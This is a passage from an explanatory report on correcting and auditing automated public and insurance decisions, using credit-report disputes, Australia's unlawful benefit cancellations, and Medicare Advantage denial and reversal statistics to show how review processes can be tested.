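Neither article requires anyone to change a decision. A lender that corrects its record of an applicant's income can still leave last month's refusal in place. An organisation should therefore keep a list of the decisions and scores that relied on each entry, so that staff review them when that entry is corrected.

### Disputing an entry in a US credit report

Credit bureaus collect reports on borrowers from lenders and sell them to other lenders, landlords and employers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets out what happens when someone disputes an entry:

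1. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the company that supplied the entry.
2. That company investigates and reports back.
3. The bureau must finish within 30 days of receiving the dispute. It can take up to 45 if the person sends further relevant information during that time.
4. If the entry is inaccurate or incomplete, or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it.
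5. The bureau then has five business days to tell the person the result.

If the dispute fails, the person can add a short statement to the file. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it offers help with writing one.

Under this procedure, if a lender doesn't answer, the bureau can't verify the entry and has to remove it. The party that made the allegation therefore bears the consequences of failing to support it, the opposite of how Michigan's MiDAS treated a missing response.

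The investigation is the weak point. Credit bureaus usually send disputes to the lender through an automated system that reduces the person's explanation to a code and a brief summary. The lender may then do little more than compare the disputed entry with its own database. If the mistake began there, the two will match and the lender will confirm the error. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax, one of the three national bureaus, to pay US$15 million over its handling of disputes. It found that Equifax had ignored documents people sent in and had let deleted errors return to their files.

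A bureau can lawfully restore a deleted entry if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate, but the bureau must then tell the person within five business days. The bureau notifies recipients of the old report about a deletion only if the person asks. The person can request this for employers who received the report in the past two years and others who received it in the past six months. Many people won't know to ask, so the GDPR's automatic notice is the better default.

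A dispute can succeed within the deadline and still be too late to help. Someone who is refused a flat because another person's unpaid loan was listed on their report by mistake may have the report corrected five weeks later, but by then the landlord will have found a different tenant.

### Correcting many decisions at once

When a system causes the errors, an agency that waits for people to complain will leave most of the damage uncorrected, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed. The agency can usually find the errors more easily than the people affected can, because it keeps a copy of each decision.

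Software at Australia's employment department, DEWR, cancelled people's benefits without an official exercising the discretion that the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examines how the department tried to correct these cancellations. DEWR had identified 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, and had reviewed every case without waiting for complaints. By 1 December, it had recommended compensation for 651 people and paid 604 of them.

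The Ombudsman still found the approach unfair, largely because of how DEWR assessed loss. The department compensated only people whose benefit would have continued if an official had considered the question properly. It reasoned that the government's compensation scheme pays for actual harm, and that people whose benefit an official would have cancelled anyway had suffered none. The Ombudsman replied that these people had still lost their income unlawfully, which immediately affected whether they could afford basic necessities.

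The department's argument has some merit in principle, but it depends on evidence that the department probably didn't have. Nobody had asked these job seekers why cancellation might be the wrong response, so the files contained little about this. In a related type of assessment, 61% of findings between July and September 2024 that a person could not meet the requirements were based on newly disclosed information. A reviewer who works from an old file will miss this kind of information.

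People the department turned down could send more information, but for some of them more than three years had passed. Only 54 of about 313 did. The department had paused cancellations in July 2024, announced the pause in February 2025 and first wrote to the people affected in June 2025. In between, Services Australia sent at least one job seeker a letter warning of a cancellation that could no longer happen.

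The first letter didn't say when or why the cancellation had happened. The letter announcing compensation didn't give the amount, which came separately, so recipients couldn't tell whether it was right. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a further claim.

The average award was about A$1,440, roughly the benefit lost over four weeks. Paying the other 313 people the same amount would have cost about A$450,000. Some would have received money for a period when they had a job, but the department could have avoided guessing what an official would have decided and could have paid everyone months earlier. Paying everyone looks like the better choice for a group this small.

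First Nations people made up 46% of those whose benefits the system unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of all those who lost benefits had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. A process that depends on people finding old papers and writing a persuasive letter is likely to fail many of them.

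The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Eight days later, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced funding for compensation, with a "targeted approach" focused on people most likely to have suffered harm. Officials would consider whether a person had found a job, earned too much to qualify or received another benefit at the time. Benefit reductions and cancellations stayed on hold. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) put the wider package at A$44 million, most of it for human decision-makers.

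Targeting payments makes more sense for a larger group. The Ombudsman also noted concerns about cancellations under a different section of the same law, citing a *Guardian* article that reported more than 300,000 people were affected. Paying each of them A$1,440 would cost over A$430 million, and many may have stopped needing the benefit because they found work. The department can check earnings and payment records for this without contacting anyone. It could then automatically pay people whose records show no other income, and write only to those whose position is unclear.

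These experiences suggest a workable order for a bulk correction:

1. Stop the faulty step, and tell staff and the public that it has stopped.
2. Search for every decision the fault could have affected, including decisions under other sections of the law.
3. Pay the standard loss automatically, and send a letter that identifies the decision, explains the mistake and shows how staff calculated the amount.
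4. Offer help with claiming further losses, such as rent arrears or loan interest, on the same form.
5. Remove the consequences still on file, such as penalty points, debts and fraud markers, and tell every organisation that received them.

The agency should also keep the list open. Some people will have moved, and others will have died, leaving relatives who don't know that a payment is due.

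## Testing whether the review process works

Australia's employment department tested its benefit software before every release, but the software still cancelled hundreds of people's payments unlawfully. The tests compared the code with the department's own business rules, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that they also compared it with the law. The Ombudsman advises testing an automated system against the legislation and repeating the tests after every modification. Agencies should also repeat them when the law changes, because the Australian software became unlawful without anyone altering it.

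Someone who has to accept or reject a system can use the tests below before it goes live and again while it is running.

| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The system names gaps | Remove one operative fact from a complete file | It decides anyway, or asks for something else |
| A hold stops every adverse step | Put a fictional case on hold and run all scheduled jobs past the deadline | A payment falls, or a debt collector receives the case |
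| A request reaches the person | Telephone a random sample of people who did not reply | They never received it, or can't say what it asked for |
| New evidence reaches the reviewer | Send a marked document by post, upload and telephone | The reviewer decides without seeing it, or asks for it again |
| The reviewer can change the result | Have a reviewer reject each type of result | The screen has no such option, or the payment stays the same |
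| The log contains reasons | Give a second official only the log and ask why the result changed | The official can't name the fact that changed it |
| Corrections reach the source | Correct a test entry, then repeat the original data match | The same flag comes back |

If a hold fails or a reviewer can't change a result, the buyer should reject the system until somebody fixes it, because the fault will probably recur in every similar case. A system may find some gaps and miss others, so before seeing any results, the buyer should set the share it must find to pass.

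### Removing a fact from a complete file

1. Choose closed cases with complete files and undisputed outcomes.
2. Copy each file under a fictional name and remove one operative fact everywhere it appears. If a form and a letter both mention hospital treatment, edit both.
3. Put the altered and unaltered copies through the live process, mixed in with ordinary work, and block any real payment or letter.
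4. Count how often the process stops on altered files, how often it names the missing fact, and how often it stops on unaltered ones.

The Colorado researchers built SPEC's benchmark in a similar way, but an agency's own files make a more realistic test.

Some of the altered files should lack a fact that can't affect the outcome. If Anna was away for only five weeks, the reason for her trip makes no difference, so the system would waste her time by stopping to ask for it.

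A short run of successful tests is weak evidence that a system rarely misses gaps. A system that misses 10% of gaps still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 tests in a row, so 30 straight passes only support the claim that it misses no more than about 10%. Supporting a claim of no more than about 1% takes about 300 passes in a row.

### Adding a circumstance that should change the outcome

Suppose the test file shows Anna's twelve-week absence and gives no reason for it, which puts her four weeks over the limit. The tester adds a hospital letter about her daughter's treatment to one copy. Another copy gets a letter of similar length from friends she was visiting. Only the hospital letter should change the outcome. If both letters do, the reviewer may be responding to the presence of a letter without weighing its contents.

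If neither letter changes anything, the reviewer may have misread the rule or never received the evidence. Sending the letter through each channel claimants use helps to tell these explanations apart. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes an insurer that refused a patient Botox for incontinence because it said it lacked records of her earlier treatment, although they were already in its file.

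The same report describes a programming error that stopped software from sending certain payment claims to staff for manual review. The insurer thought the error might have affected 163 other claims. A tester could have found it by submitting one such claim and checking whether the claim reached the staff queue.

### Running scheduled jobs against a hold

The tester first lists every program that can cut a payment, start a collection or send data to someone who can do either. The tester then creates two fictional cases that are identical except that one is on hold. In a copy of the live system, the tester moves the clock past each deadline and lets the nightly and monthly jobs run.

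The test case without a hold should lose its payment. If it doesn't, the job may not have run, and the continued payment in the other case doesn't show that the hold works. The tester should then confirm the fictional claimant's entitlement, lift the hold, and check that the system doesn't make the postponed cut.

The list has to include programs that act under other sections of the law, such as the one that cancelled 45 Australians' payments after the July 2024 pause. That program enforced a "reconnection requirement" that people had to meet within four weeks, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. DEWR planned to restart these cancellations in October 2026, and has committed to testing and mapping every decision process that might affect a payment.

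### What a reversal rate leaves out

Once a system is live, agencies often judge it by its *reversal rate*, the share of challenged decisions that they change. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims. Fifty people challenge their refusals and the agency reverses 40, a reversal rate of 80%. It then checks a random 100 of the other 950 refusals and finds 12 wrong.

| | Refusals | Wrong refusals found | Estimated wrong refusals |
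|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Not challenged | 950 | 12 in a sample of 100 | 114 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 154 |

The estimate is that about 15% of refusals were wrong, and that nearly three-quarters of those were never challenged. Applying the reversal rate to all refusals would give a figure of 800 wrong refusals, which is far too high because people who challenge a refusal tend to have stronger cases than those who don't. Counting only successful challenges would give 40, which is far too low because many people with good cases never challenge.

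The sample is small, so the estimate is rough. With 12 errors in 100 refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 7% to 20%. That puts the total number of wrong refusals between about 107 and 228, or 11% to 23% of all refusals. Even at the low end, most of the wrong refusals went unchallenged. If the agency checked 400 refusals and found the same error rate, the range would narrow to about 130 to 180.

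The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes by the checkers. If they wrongly marked 5% of correct refusals as errors, the true error rate among unchallenged cases would be about 7%, and the total about 110. Having two people check some of the same files independently would show how often they disagree.

Checkers can also miss errors if they look only at the file. If five of the 12 errors were visible there and the other seven emerged only when a checker telephoned the claimant, a file check alone would have put the total below 90. The telephone calls are the most useful part of checking a process meant to find missing evidence.

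US states already sample refused unemployment claims under a federal programme called Denied Claims Accuracy. They draw separate samples for refusals based on past earnings, how a job ended and continuing eligibility, according to the programme's *Supporting Statement Part B*. *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the National Employment Law Project, explains how to use the results to look for wrongful refusals.

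A specimen report from the US Department of Labor, for an imaginary state, shows why it helps to sample each type of refusal separately. About 12% of refusals over earnings are improper, as are about 12% of those over continuing eligibility, compared with 0.8% of those over how a job ended. With about 130 cases in each group, the margin on the two higher rates is roughly plus or minus six percentage points. The lower rate comes from one error in 131 cases, and its printed margin of 1.5 points would allow a negative error rate. A better method for such small numbers gives an upper limit of about 4%.

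### Medicare Advantage denials and appeals

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's Medicare insurance, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Nearly all their members need *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval in advance, for some types of care. KFF, a health research organisation, gives the latest programme-wide totals in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to enter a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay.

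| | Invented agency | All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Skilled nursing, 19 insurers, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | Not specified | 7.7% (4.1 million) | 12% |
| Denials challenged | 5% | 11.5% | 18% |
| Challenges that succeeded | 80% | 80.7% | 95% |
| Denials reversed after a challenge | 4% | About 9% | About 17% |

The figures for the whole programme include partial denials and partial reversals. By these figures, about 3.6 million denials were never appealed, and the reversal rate can't show how many of those were wrong.

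The inspector general's 2022 report came closer to an answer by checking a random sample, much as the invented agency did. Coding experts, and doctors where necessary, examined 247 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% interval of 9% to 19%. Requests that met the rules and were approved on reversal within three months made up only 2.8% of all denied requests, so about four in five of the questionable denials still stood.

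Some of those denials may have been permissible at the time, because guidance did not clearly say how far insurers could add their own clinical criteria. A federal rule has since restricted this practice, so the share may now be lower. However, the inspectors used records that the insurers held or supplied, so they could have missed patients whose doctors never sent the decisive document.

Insurers have also published figures for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The fall from 81% to 67% doesn't show that first decisions improved, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers and weights each insurer by its number of members instead of its number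 of appeals. This weighting gives more influence to Kaiser Permanente, which had the lowest reversal rate in both years and whose members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024.

A high reversal rate may mean that insurers wrongly refuse requests, or that doctors send the necessary documents only on appeal. It can also reflect a strong appeal system. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to review the appeal carefully. Removing the automatic independent review might lower the reversal rate and leave more patients without care.

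Denial rates need the same caution. In 2024, UnitedHealth's rate was three times Elevance's, but it required approval much less often.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per 100 members | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 12.8 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 12.8 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 35.7 |

The first three insurers denied almost the same number of requests per member. For the new metrics, insurers only have to publish percentages, not counts like these, so a reported reversal rate of 0% may mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

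Denial and reversal rates also differ widely between services, which is easy to miss in an overall average. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. On appeal, insurers reversed 36% of the denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, according to MedCity News (2026). These reversal rates are much lower than the 95% for skilled nursing, but because insurers denied a much larger share of requests for these two services, patients could still be losing more care that they need.

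An audit can miss all of this if it examines the wrong stage. UnitedHealth's latest internal review found minor problems in how its insurance arm develops medical policies, but it did not evaluate how the company applies those policies to patients (Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

### What a very low or very high override rate can mean

An override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch a system's errors. If they override 10 of 1,000 results, or 1%, the system may have made 10 errors and they caught them all, or it may have made 100 and they missed 90. The rate may also be low because reviewers lacked the time, the evidence or a working override button.

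A very high override rate is just as ambiguous. The software or its data may be poor, or the system may send reviewers only the doubtful cases. Reviewers may also be overriding decisions because of facts the system has already counted, which often makes decisions worse.

Surveys of how much checking people do are not enough to establish whether a review process works. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of UK organisations using AI reported checking its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and a person can check an output without noticing that it is wrong.

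Planting files with known answers gives better evidence. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong results that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. The override rate is then

*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

The planted files give estimates of *c* and *w*, and the agency already knows *o*, so it can work out the system's error rate:

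*e* = (*o* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

In an invented example, reviewers override 5% of results, catch 40% of planted errors and wrongly change 1% of correct results. These rates imply that the system is wrong in about 10% of cases, twice the override rate, and that about 6% of all cases end with an error the reviewers missed. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A tester who plants obvious mistakes will overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch and underestimate the system's error rate.

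### Time to restore a payment, and results by group

A reversal may come too late to prevent an eviction, so the agency should measure the time from the day a payment stops to the day the money arrives. HMRC could not give its auditors this figure. The time to a first decision is a poor substitute because it excludes the time spent on appeals. In the 2025 Medicare Advantage figures, the median response to a standard request took about a day. That measure would leave out most of the delay for an 81-year-old cancer patient in the inspector general's sample, whose insurer approved a scan on appeal five weeks after the original request.

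Averages hide the longest waits, especially while cases are still open. Suppose 80 of 100 families get their money back after two weeks and the other 20 after 30 weeks. At week ten, an agency that counts only finished cases will report an average of two weeks. It would learn more from the share of families still waiting after two, four and eight weeks.

The agency should also break down the results of each stage by group, because equal reversal rates can hide unequal access to review. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 people who speak the official language well and 100 who don't. Forty people in the first group and ten in the second challenge their refusals, and the agency reverses 80% of the challenged refusals in each group. It therefore corrects 32 mistakes in the first group and only eight in the second.

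An overall denial rate can hide differences between groups of patients. In the inspector general's skilled nursing figures, insurers denied 40% of requests for nursing home residents, compared with 11% for everyone else. The two groups may have different medical needs, so the gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, and the inspectors recommended that the government find out the reasons for it. Denial rates also varied with who handled the request. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, denied 14% of requests, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

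A random sample may include too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate. If one refused claimant in twenty is homeless, a random check of 100 refusals will include only about five homeless people. The agency can check a separate sample of 100 refusals from that group, then weight each group by its share of all refusals when it calculates the overall error rate.
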